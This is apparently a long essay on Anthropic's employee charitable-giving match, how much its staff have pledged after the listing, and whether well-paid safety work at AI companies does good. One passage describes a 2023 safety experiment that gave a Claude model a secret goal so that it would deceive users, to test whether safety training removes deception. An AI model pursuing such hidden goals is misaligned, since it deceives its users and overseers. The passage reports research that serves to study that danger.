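When employees donate vested shares to charity, Anthropic gives three shares for every one from longer-serving employees and one for every one from newer employees. The one-for-one match applies to staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024, according to the plan Anthropic filed with its prospectus, as quoted by Protos. Someone who received an offer on 10 May 2024 and started work in July would still get the three-for-one match. The plan contradicts accounts that put the change at the start of 2025.

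The match is also capped. In 2022, Anthropic was already advertising a three-for-one match on donations of up to half of an employee's equity. For later hires, the limit is reportedly a quarter. An employee with $4 million of vested stock could therefore have up to $2 million in donations matched under the earlier limit, or $1 million under the later one.

| | Offer letter before 17 May 2024 | Offer letter on or after that date |
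|---|---|---|
| Employee donates | $2 million | $1 million |
| Anthropic adds | $6 million | $1 million |
| Charities receive | $8 million | $2 million |
| Employee keeps, before tax | $2 million | $3 million |

The longer-serving employee gives up twice as much as her colleague, and charities receive four times as much from her. If both gave only 10% of their stock, each would donate $400,000 and keep $3.6 million, and charities would receive $1.6 million from the longer-serving employee and $800,000 from her colleague. Tax relief lowers the cost further, since American donors can generally deduct gifts of stock that has risen in value, up to 30% of their income in a year, and carry any excess forward.

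Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* treats the match as a cost to investors. Anthropic spends no cash on it, but each share it creates for a charity slightly reduces every other shareholder's percentage of the company, including that of employees who own stock and donate nothing.

Dana joined Anthropic in March 2025, so she would have been on the one-for-one matching terms. She had about 41,600 vested shares on the day of the listing. If she gave a quarter of them, 10,400 shares, her gift would be worth $1.3 million at the closing price on 4 December, and charities would receive $2.6 million with the match. At her old job, donating $80,000 a year, she would have needed almost 33 years to give that much. After the gift, she would still have $3.9 million of vested stock, with more vesting every month.

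### Where $23 billion and $53 billion come from

The most widely repeated estimate of employee giving came from TechCrunch on the day of the listing. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's figures of about $23 billion in employees' pledges and about $53 billion in matching shares. Anthropic had disclosed only that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. Anyone estimating the employees' own pledges has to work backwards from that number, and the result depends on how many of the reserved shares are for people on the three-for-one terms.

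TechCrunch's figures are consistent with 84% of the reserved shares, or 462 million, matching gifts at three for one. Employees with that match would then have pledged a third as many shares, 154 million. The other 88 million reserved shares match gifts at one for one, so newer employees would have pledged 88 million. Pledges would total 242 million shares, worth $23 billion at the $95 a share TechCrunch used. At that price, the 550 million reserved shares are worth $52 billion, or about $53 billion if "more than 550 million" means a few million more.

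The same number of shares would be worth a very different amount at another price. *Anthropic Aktie* gives both the lowest price since the listing and the closing price on 4 December.

| Share price | Employees' pledges | Anthropic's match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (lowest, 25 November) | $17.9 billion | $40.6 billion | $58.5 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $20.1 billion | $45.7 billion | $65.7 billion |
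| $95 (TechCrunch's price) | $23.0 billion | $52.3 billion | $75.2 billion |
| $126 (close on 4 December) | $30.5 billion | $69.3 billion | $99.8 billion |

The employees' column also depends on the 84% figure. If only half the reserved shares were for people on the three-for-one terms, employees would have pledged about 367 million shares, worth $46 billion at $126 a share.

Staff have pledged 242 million shares. By a rough calculation using the price investors had paid in May, the options outstanding on 30 June covered about 1.7 billion shares, so the pledge equals about a seventh of that number. Employees also hold RSUs and shares they own outright, so the true fraction of their stock is lower, perhaps not far from the 10% that Giving What We Can asks for. Half the workforce takes no part, so those who do have on average promised a considerably larger fraction of their own stock, though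 someone who pledges only 1% also counts as a participant.

TechCrunch's full estimate was $156 billion, but most of that did not come from anyone's pay. About $80 billion was the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns and to which it has given 846.8 million Anthropic shares. Without the fund and the match, the estimate falls to $23 billion of employees' own stock, about 15% of the total.

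The fund may also grow faster than the employees' gifts. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by half. TechCrunch put the first threshold at about $124.50 a share. The shares closed above that on 4 December, but Anthropic had not yet explained in detail how it would measure these thresholds.

### From a promise to a grant

An employee who has pledged shares must transfer them before charities can benefit. She often transfers them to a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that holds money or stock she has given irrevocably. She can take her tax deduction when she makes the transfer, and she later recommends grants from the fund. A food bank or research institute gets nothing until the fund makes a grant, and American law doesn't require such a fund to pay out a minimum amount each year.

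Anthropic's gift to San Francisco, its home city, shows the difference between pledging money and distributing it. UA.News reported that the company donated $50 million. According to Canelakes, Anthropic pledged that amount to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for local nonprofits to receive through 2027. The first grants, to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other organisations, totalled $500,000, or 1% of the pledge.

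Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the shares its employees donated in August, and that in October it transferred about 28 million non-voting shares to cover the match. The employees must have given between 9 million shares, if the company matched them all three for one, and 28 million, if it matched them all one for one. At the value Anthropic's board put on the stock, employees and company together gave between $2.7 billion and $4 billion. That is a large amount by the standards of this field, but outsiders can't tell how much of it has moved from donor-advised funds to working charities.

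Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days and may end sooner, after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. The small sums transferred so far therefore don't show that employees are breaking their promises, but it is also too early to tell who will give away half their stock and who will find reasons to keep it.

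Some pledged shares will never reach a charity. An employee who leaves before her shares vest cannot give them away, as happened to the man in Stock's article. Others may change their minds. Torres told Transformer that leading effective altruists had drifted from their values before. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, said that very rich people often give modestly or not at all at first, partly because they are busy. He expected Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually.

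Opinions differ on how quickly the money will be given away. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund providers that Anthropic works with, expects this younger generation to give quickly because it already sees the effects of AI. He also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks AI wealth comes with a sense of danger that should spur its owners to act, but he thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

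### The founders' 80%

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a far larger share than Giving What We Can asks for. In its prospectus, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom, and their own lock-up restricts them from selling shares for up to a year.

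The founders' pledges have grown greatly in value, though the percentage pledged has stayed the same. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would make the seven pledges worth about $21 billion. By the time of the listing, the Associated Press valued them at $112 billion. The prospectus lists between 232 million and 245 million shares for each founder, and 80% of seven such holdings at $83 a share comes to roughly that amount. At $126 a share, the pledges are worth about $170 billion, more than five times what all the other employees have promised from their stock.

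A founder who keeps this promise will still have about $6 billion. Nate Soares gave up a smaller share, an estimated 56% of his pay, but lived on $66,250. Percentages are a reasonable way to compare sacrifices among people on ordinary salaries, but they are a poor measure of what a billionaire goes without.

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*. The published numbers add up to about 18%. The seven founders' pledges, which they can cancel at any time, cover about 8% of the company. The Public Benefit Fund accounts for another 5%, the match for 3.2% and the other employees' own gifts for 1.4%.

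### Which causes expect the money

Employees choose the charities. Employees and institutions told TechCrunch that much of the money would probably go to organisations connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research. Donors who lack the time can leave the decision to advisers such as Coefficient Giving, which seeks donors who give more than $250,000 a year and runs separate funds for AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services.

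Much of the donated money may go to causes unrelated to AI. GiveWell's recommended charities pay for malaria medicines, bed nets, vaccines and food supplements. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected others to give more money for such work. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been building a supply of cheap mobile phones so that it can reach many more people if donations jump. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has got to know a couple of Anthropic employees and the advisers who help such people plan their giving. Its director considers the advisers the more useful contacts.

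Some employees prefer to give to politics. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, according to Transformer. One AI safety researcher, whose employer Transformer doesn't name, reported giving $129,000 to similar political causes in 2025, more than he earned that year. Donors can't deduct political gifts as charitable contributions or make them from a donor-advised fund.

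AI safety may struggle to spend its share of the donations. If 1% of the $100 billion in employee pledges and matching went to the field, the resulting $1 billion could pay $300,000 a year for three years to each of the about 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. A tenth of the $100 billion would exceed the total that Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, has directed to all its causes since 2014, which is a little over $8 billion. But AI safety organisations already lack senior researchers who can supervise new staff, and more money doesn't quickly fix that shortage.

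This affects engineers at other companies who earn to give. Kaufman argued in December 2025 that donors who expected a lot of Anthropic money should give before it arrived. Suppose a charity will get $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A gift of $100,000 would add 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year. By the same reasoning, Dana's $80,000 a year from an ordinary technology job will do less once the large gifts start, at least for charities that receive them.

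### Charities that depend on one share price

A safety nonprofit that relies on this money could lose much of its funding suddenly. In 2022, charities that had counted on grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund lost them when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed, and some had to return money they had already received. Anthropic's shares lost a third of their value between the opening trade and the low point six days later. If a nonprofit had hired 20 people because it was promised a gift of stock, a fall like that could force it to lay off several of them.

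Kaufman has replied that the comparison with FTX goes too far. Anthropic sells a real product, and its employees earned their stock legitimately, so he doesn't expect anyone to claw back their donations even if the whole industry collapses. Charities and donor-advised funds can also sell the shares once they are free to, after which the price no longer affects them. Tying charities' funding to the value of AI companies may also be useful, because if those companies are growing very fast, safety work is probably more urgent, and the charities would have more money then.

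That reply applies to gifts already made, but not to future gifts from donors who still hold most of their wealth in Anthropic stock and plan to give a little each year. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely heavily on any one funder. But a charity with 50 donors at Anthropic still, in effect, relies on one company for its income.

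Even after the donated shares are sold, donors still have a financial interest in the shares they keep. An employee who gives away $1 million of stock and keeps $3 million loses money if a campaign to halt AI development succeeds. According to the publication Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI will receive little of the money, while organisations whose work makes Anthropic look responsible will receive a lot. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson says they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it.

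Auditors face the sharpest conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy recommends independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees.

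Some of the organisations that watch or oppose the AI companies will have to do without the coming gifts, so a donation from an engineer with no stake in an AI company can help them, even though it is small by comparison. METR could take Dana's $80,000 from her old job with much less worry than a larger sum from someone at Anthropic, and PauseAI may have few other sources of money.

### Ten per cent or half the salary

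Leo, the experienced researcher, has an offer of $600,000 from a frontier company. He could accept and give away 10%, accept and give away half, as Kaufman does, or take a nonprofit job at $300,000. The table shows one year of each choice, with the match applied to gifts of Anthropic stock. New staff can't get the better match, so the row for that match describes a colleague who joined Anthropic in 2023 and earns the same amount.

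| | Gives up | Keeps, before tax | Charities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donates 10%, no match | $60,000 | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| Donates 10%, matched one for one | $60,000 | $540,000 | $120,000 |
| Donates 10%, matched three for one | $60,000 | $540,000 | $240,000 |
| Donates half, no match | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Takes the nonprofit job | $300,000 | $300,000 | His work, but no money |

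The person who gives up half his pay bears five times the cost of the 10% donor. Yet the colleague from 2023 moves nearly as much money as someone who donates half without a match, and would move the same amount by giving 12.5% of her pay, or $75,000.

The value of Leo's pay cut to the nonprofit is harder to estimate. If it would otherwise have paid $600,000 for someone as good, he saves it $300,000 a year, just as if he had taken full pay and donated the difference. If an almost equally good candidate would have accepted $300,000, the nonprofit gains only the small difference in quality between them, and a donation would have helped it more. The shortage of senior researchers makes the first case more likely for Leo than for Mina, the recent graduate.

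A windfall further widens the gap between what a donor gives up and what charities receive. The longer-serving employee who donates 10% of $4 million in stock gives up $400,000, and charities receive $1.6 million. Someone who works at a nonprofit for four years at half of a $600,000 salary gives up $1.2 million, three times as much, and doesn't end up with a fortune.

Critics who complain of altruism without sacrifice are largely right that an Anthropic employee who gives away 10% of their pay sacrifices little, since they remain very rich. Effective altruists would answer that they judge giving by its results, and a net protects a child from malaria just as well when the donor can easily afford it. That answer is weaker if the donor earned the money by making AI more dangerous, because that harm would have to be subtracted from the good the donation does.

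## Does working inside an AI company do the good claimed for it?

A well-paid safety role counts as altruism only if the work makes AI less dangerous. Nobody can observe how the world would have gone without one researcher or one team, so whether the work does this has to be judged largely by argument. Some of these arguments can be compared with what companies and their employees have done.

### What safety staff can do from inside

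AI companies control the most capable models, and people who study how such models fail need to experiment on them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at Anthropic about a version of its model, Claude, that would deliberately deceive its users. The researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to give it one goal the user knew about and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then check whether standard safety training removed the deception. An outsider could try this on a model whose developer lets anyone modify it, but not on Claude.

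80,000 Hours argues that companies can also offer more computing power, better information and stronger colleagues. But some employees have little more access to models than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

Safety staff may also influence decisions. In 2023, Anthropic wrote a "responsible scaling policy", which ties the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. 80,000 Hours thinks this helped prompt OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within about a year. If so, a few people at one company affected how three companies handle dangerous models. But companies can rewrite their own policies, and a critical post on the EA Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its own, for instance by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses.

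Anthropic's leaders argue more broadly that a company can lead on safety only if it builds advanced models itself. A responsible company could test its models for danger and warn everyone else, and governments might take its warnings more seriously than an outsider's. If this is right, even the engineer who runs Anthropic's billing system is contributing to safety. But all the leading companies face the same commercial pressure, which 80,000 Hours expects to make them behave more alike. It therefore advises applicants to judge a company's intentions by costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and not only by what the company and its staff say. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of very advanced AI. Several senior members left in 2024, reportedly because the team hadn't received it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

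### How the same work can add to the danger

Safety research can make AI more useful and therefore speed up its development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers they prefer. This helps control models, but it also helped turn them into popular products, which attract investment in more powerful models. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much of this kind of research reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

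Some jobs may be safety roles in name only. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Eevee, 2023) asks effective altruists not to judge people who do safety work at these companies. A commenter, Habryka, replied that a company can easily label a job "AI Safety" when its main purpose is to make money. He worried that companies could hire talented altruists this way and leave the world worse off.

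Speeding up AI could have some benefits. If researchers slow down while factories keep producing chips, a later breakthrough could run on far more computing power at once, leaving society less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but still thinks people should generally avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI.

A respected researcher also lends her employer credibility. Executives can warn that AI might be catastrophic, point to their safety teams, and conclude that they should build it before someone less careful does. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". An excellent researcher may be more useful for this than a mediocre one, because outsiders trust her more.

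Each senior person who joins a frontier company can't work for the organisations that check it. If METR and Anthropic both want to hire Leo, the experienced researcher from the earlier examples, and he joins Anthropic, METR may have to test Anthropic's models with someone less able. Concentrating safety researchers in one company can also make them think alike and discourage them from criticising it.

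These drawbacks are much smaller for some jobs than for others. Stopping thieves from copying a dangerous model probably does good even at an irresponsible company, but a safety engineer who makes a chatbot more pleasant to use may mostly be helping to sell it.

### Would someone else do the job anyway?

80,000 Hours finds it unconvincing to defend a harmful job at an AI company by saying that plenty of others would take it. A company tries to hire the best candidate, so the runner-up would probably do the harmful work less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case another good applicant increases the total amount of work they can do. In August 2026, Anthropic had more than 500 open jobs, including over 60 in AI research and engineering (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Even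 if someone else would certainly do the job, 80,000 Hours sees a strong moral case for refusing work one believes to be harmful.

Replaceability also reduces the credit a person can claim for doing a useful job. Suppose Dana and another candidate, Omar, both apply to a frontier company's safety team, and a nonprofit will hire whichever of them the company doesn't get. The figures are invented and measure risk reduction in points per year.

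| | At the company | At the nonprofit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana joins the company | Dana, 100 | Omar, 50 | 150 |
| Dana joins the nonprofit | Omar, 80 | Dana, 60 | 140 |

Dana's work at the company is worth 100 points, but the world gains only 10 from her choosing it over the nonprofit. If she could achieve 75 points at the nonprofit, the second row would total 155, and she would do more good there. If the company had no other suitable candidate, Omar's work would not depend on her choice, and the gain would be 40 points, the difference between her 100 at the company and her 60 at the nonprofit.

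Leo is probably harder to replace than Mina because senior researchers are in short supply. An engineer who argues that she would be easy to replace in a capabilities job can't consistently claim to be irreplaceable in a safety job, unless she has reason to think good safety candidates are scarcer.

### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his decision to join an AI company more fully than most people have. He left Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, in late 2025, after almost seven years of research on how AI might transform or destroy civilisation. Anthropic hired him to help design Claude's constitution, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have.

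He thought the work suited his background, and he wanted to see up close how a company develops the technology he had been writing about. But he acknowledged the important objection that the worst danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, and that a better-written constitution may not make those models any safer. He replied that an obedient model could also cause a catastrophe if its instructions were subtly wrong, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for. The constitution's wording might also affect how reliably models obey, and could help prevent people from using AI to seize power.

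Carlsmith puts the chance that companies like Anthropic are building something that destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. In his view, the only good justification for trying is that someone else might do it anyway. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company, and it has a similar weakness. If Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, it speeds up development as well as doing work that another company might have done.

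He still judged that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He expected the company to set good standards, share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation, but he distrusted any argument that relied on it doing these things at crippling commercial cost. He thought the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, but noted that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Some would presumably be working at nonprofits or in government.

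For Carlsmith, Anthropic's overall effect did not settle whether to join, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. Ordinarily, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so working for a harmful company does harm. But her own work can outweigh that harm if it pushes in a different direction, as Carlsmith thought was true of Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another Anthropic safety researcher. He accepted that joining would add to the concentration of safety researchers at one company.

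Before starting, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for public writing about his own work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear he was speaking for himself. He also planned to stay in touch with people who held different views, and to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or the company's stock lost its value. If he couldn't write as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to resign.

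A reader named Adam asked Carlsmith why he was taking equity, since he might have to give advice that would cost him a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He decided to accept the stock for now, partly because he could donate it, but also because he wanted financial security, freedom to choose later jobs and money to help his family. He said he might give it up later if his role or the situation changed.

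His openness makes his case unusually useful, but his circumstances were favourable. He was well known, had already published his views, and could negotiate the right to keep writing. Dana would be unlikely to get such terms. His main protection against the influence of equity is that he will reconsider it later, but by then the equity may have affected his judgement.

### How pay can weaken the good

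On most working days, a safety researcher's pay doesn't conflict with safety. If she finds a bug in a test for dangerous behaviour, fixing it benefits both her employer and the public. Her interests diverge from the public's when honest advice would cost the company a lot of money, for instance by delaying an important model. These occasions may be rare, but they are probably when a safety team matters most.

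Stock can keep people in a job after they have stopped believing in it. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested, so it no longer depended on their staying. If the unvested portion keeps someone in a useless role for two years, the public loses whatever she would have achieved elsewhere.

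Employees may also hold back criticism. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. According to another account in the article, claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

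These restrictions would exist even if the jobs paid badly, but high pay makes defying them more expensive. The restrictions also undermine one of the best arguments for working inside, that employees can discover dangers that outsiders can't and then warn the public.

Views can also change more gradually. 80,000 Hours warns that a company's staff are unusually likely to believe in its decisions, so a new employee hears their arguments more often than the objections. If she changes her mind, it would be hard for her to tell whether she did so for good reasons or just got used to what her colleagues think.

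One Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith's post thought that his equity had very little effect on his judgement. He had pledged half of it to charity and said he hardly thought about it when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He considered social influences far stronger, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views at least ten times as much as equity did. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both offered only personal judgement, and no experiment has compared safety researchers with and without equity.

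Pledging stock to charity doesn't remove the conflict either. A donor who plans to sell every share to buy malaria nets has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise. The Anthropic employee acknowledged this and said his colleagues' much larger pledges already gave him nearly the same reason.

One remedy Carlsmith mentioned is to give safety staff cash of equal value instead of stock. They would then gain nothing directly from a higher share price, though they might still fear losing a large salary. High pay for safety roles may itself do some good, because if the pay were lower, researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work.

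### The employees' letter of July 2026

More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of that day's list, which had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Carlsmith also signed the statement.

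This is some evidence against the idea that money keeps staff quiet, since slower development could reduce the value of the signatories' stock, but it is limited because they took little risk with their employers. Dario Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

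The request was also modest. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it did not call on any company to slow down at the time. A slowdown that applied to every company would hurt each of them less than slowing down alone, because none would fall behind its rivals. Staff could therefore support one without asking their own employer to slow down alone.

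Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a rough count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the evening of its launch, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The count used LinkedIn for the size of each workforce, and many people may not have seen the letter yet. Nearly a quarter of the signatures on the saved list were anonymous, including some from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those signatories may have worried about their managers, future employers or strangers online.

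By backing the letter, the companies' executives may have made it safe for their staff to sign, or they may have backed it because so many of their staff were worried. Both could be true, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

The statement's compromise wording probably helped attract signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, welcomed the statement as progress but thought it badly understated the danger. He compared the signatories to engineers who fear their bridge may collapse but begin by praising how much it could improve commutes. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but thought fewer people would have signed it. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder.

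A different letter is better evidence that staff will oppose their employers' commercial interests. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories called for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take over an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. They were asking their own employers to accept limits that could cost the companies business. Resignations such as Kokotajlo's and Coxon's are even stronger evidence, because both men gave up money or expected to. Coxon had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" less than two months before he left Anthropic.

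Employees can force a company to change course when enough of them agree. In 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, staff threatened to leave and he returned. But they used their power to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of dishonesty, not to make the company more cautious.

Anthropic has made choices that looked expensive. It refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Axios notes that these decisions may not have reduced Anthropic's overall revenue, since its Claude app reached the top of the US app store charts after the dispute with the military.

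Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. A month later, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay that coincided with a sharp rise in its share price. The delay is some evidence against his first conclusion but weaker evidence about the second, because investors did not obviously punish the company for it.

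### Applicants who want the money

Amodei has privately questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons, according to a source quoted by Axios. One applicant remembered an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy, and the interviewer hadn't seemed to like it.

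A former employee said the company suggests these questions but doesn't fully script them, which may explain why other applicants remember a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the interview had not always included the more specific question. Online posts suggest that Anthropic was already asking it in 2025, well before its listing.

The question about the mission is a weak test of motives, because applicants lose nothing by giving the answer the company wants. Some were paying thousands of dollars for private coaching to get these jobs, and they could rehearse that answer too. Fore reports that in August 2026 Anthropic advertised salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any stock, for experienced software engineers.

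A year earlier, Amodei had been more confident. When Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay packages, he said that some of his staff wouldn't talk to its chief executive, and that Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, which he said was impossible. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports research that supports part of this. About 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But Google DeepMind kept 78%, so Anthropic's mission may explain little of the difference. The Anthropic employees who stayed also became much richer as the share price rose, so we can't tell from their decision whether they cared more about safety or money.

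Lower pay would put off some of the applicants who mainly want to be rich, but it would also put off good researchers with expensive mortgages or better offers. A person who joins for the money may still do excellent safety research while the company supports it. Their motive will matter if the company has to choose between safety and its share price, and Anthropic's employees may have some say in that choice. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing employees and founders together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

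## Did high pay lead technologists to care about AI risk?

The first technologists to worry about AI risk began years before safety work paid well, so high pay can't explain their concern. It may have made the risk easier for some later technologists to believe in. Psychologists and economists have shown that people bend their judgement towards their own interests when the evidence is open to interpretation. But their experiments involved court cases and small gifts, and nobody seems to have published data that would test whether pay influenced technologists' views on AI risk.

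### How self-interest changes what people believe

The best-known experiments on how self-interest biases judgment use an invented lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27 pages of testimony and background. In each pair, one student played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and the other played the defendant. Before bargaining, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and accurate guesses earned a reward. In the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. About a third of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though delay cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees every five minutes. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the students' own views about accidents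 can't explain the gap.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and all but one pair settled. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Effective altruists often discuss motivated reasoning, but this evidence suggests that knowing about it does little to protect them from it.

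The bias also depends on when people learn what they stand to gain. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace it to the selective way people weigh evidence. Students who learned which side they were on only after reading the file were much less biased. In a 2020 experiment by Uri Gneezy and colleagues, advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for choosing a particular one. Those who heard about the commission before comparing the investments gave more biased advice than those who heard about it afterwards. By analogy, an engineer who knows what safety jobs pay before she considers the arguments about AI is more likely to fool herself than one who makes up her mind first.

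Experience doesn't reliably remove the bias. Babcock and Loewenstein also found it in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier researchers had found it in practising lawyers, who argue for a client's interests rather than their own.

People also use uncertainty as an excuse to keep their money. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) first measured how much the American Red Cross would have to receive before each of 100 Stanford students would give up $10. The average was $17.30 for the 57 students in her main analysis. Another 42 kept the $10 even when the charity would have received $30. She then added a risk that the charity would get nothing. A 5% risk lowered the value the students put on a gift by 8% when they were choosing only between payments to the charity, but by 32% when they were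 choosing between the gift and money for themselves.

This tendency could make people more or less concerned about AI. If a safety nonprofit asks Dana for $80,000, she has a better excuse to refuse than if a malaria charity asked, because nobody can show that her money will reduce the risk. But if a frontier company offers her $600,000 to work on the same problem, she gets paid whether or not the work helps, and she may stop minding the uncertainty. Someone who demanded strong evidence before donating to AI safety, but very little before taking a well-paid job in it, would be behaving much as the critics suspect.

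None of these experiments involved choosing a career or a cause. An engineer chooses her own side and has years to reconsider it, unlike the business students, who were assigned one for an afternoon. More time may not help her much, though, because someone trying to prevent human extinction gets nothing like a court verdict to learn from. Babcock and colleagues doubted that even litigants would learn from experience, since they would need many disappointing verdicts and could always blame the judge.

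The students' roles shifted their estimates of a court award, but didn't persuade anyone that an accident had happened. The prospect of a good job may well raise an engineer's estimate of AI risk from, say, 5% to 10%, but the experiments give much less support to the idea that it could make engineers fear AI if they otherwise wouldn't.

### When people began to worry, and when it began to pay

If money caused the belief, the prospect of money had to come first.

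| Period | Concern about AI risk | Pay for acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Yudkowsky concludes that making AI safe may be a problem in its own right | Little, by his own account |
| 2012 to 2015 | MacAskill writes that existential risk dwarfs poverty; Soares leaves Google for MIRI; AI dominates a movement conference | $66,250 for Soares in 2015; hardly any safety jobs at companies |
| 2016 to 2020 | Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours make AI a priority | A small number of company jobs, some of them very well paid |
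| 2021 to 2024 | About 400 people work full-time on AI safety by 2022 | Company salaries, plus stock of uncertain value |
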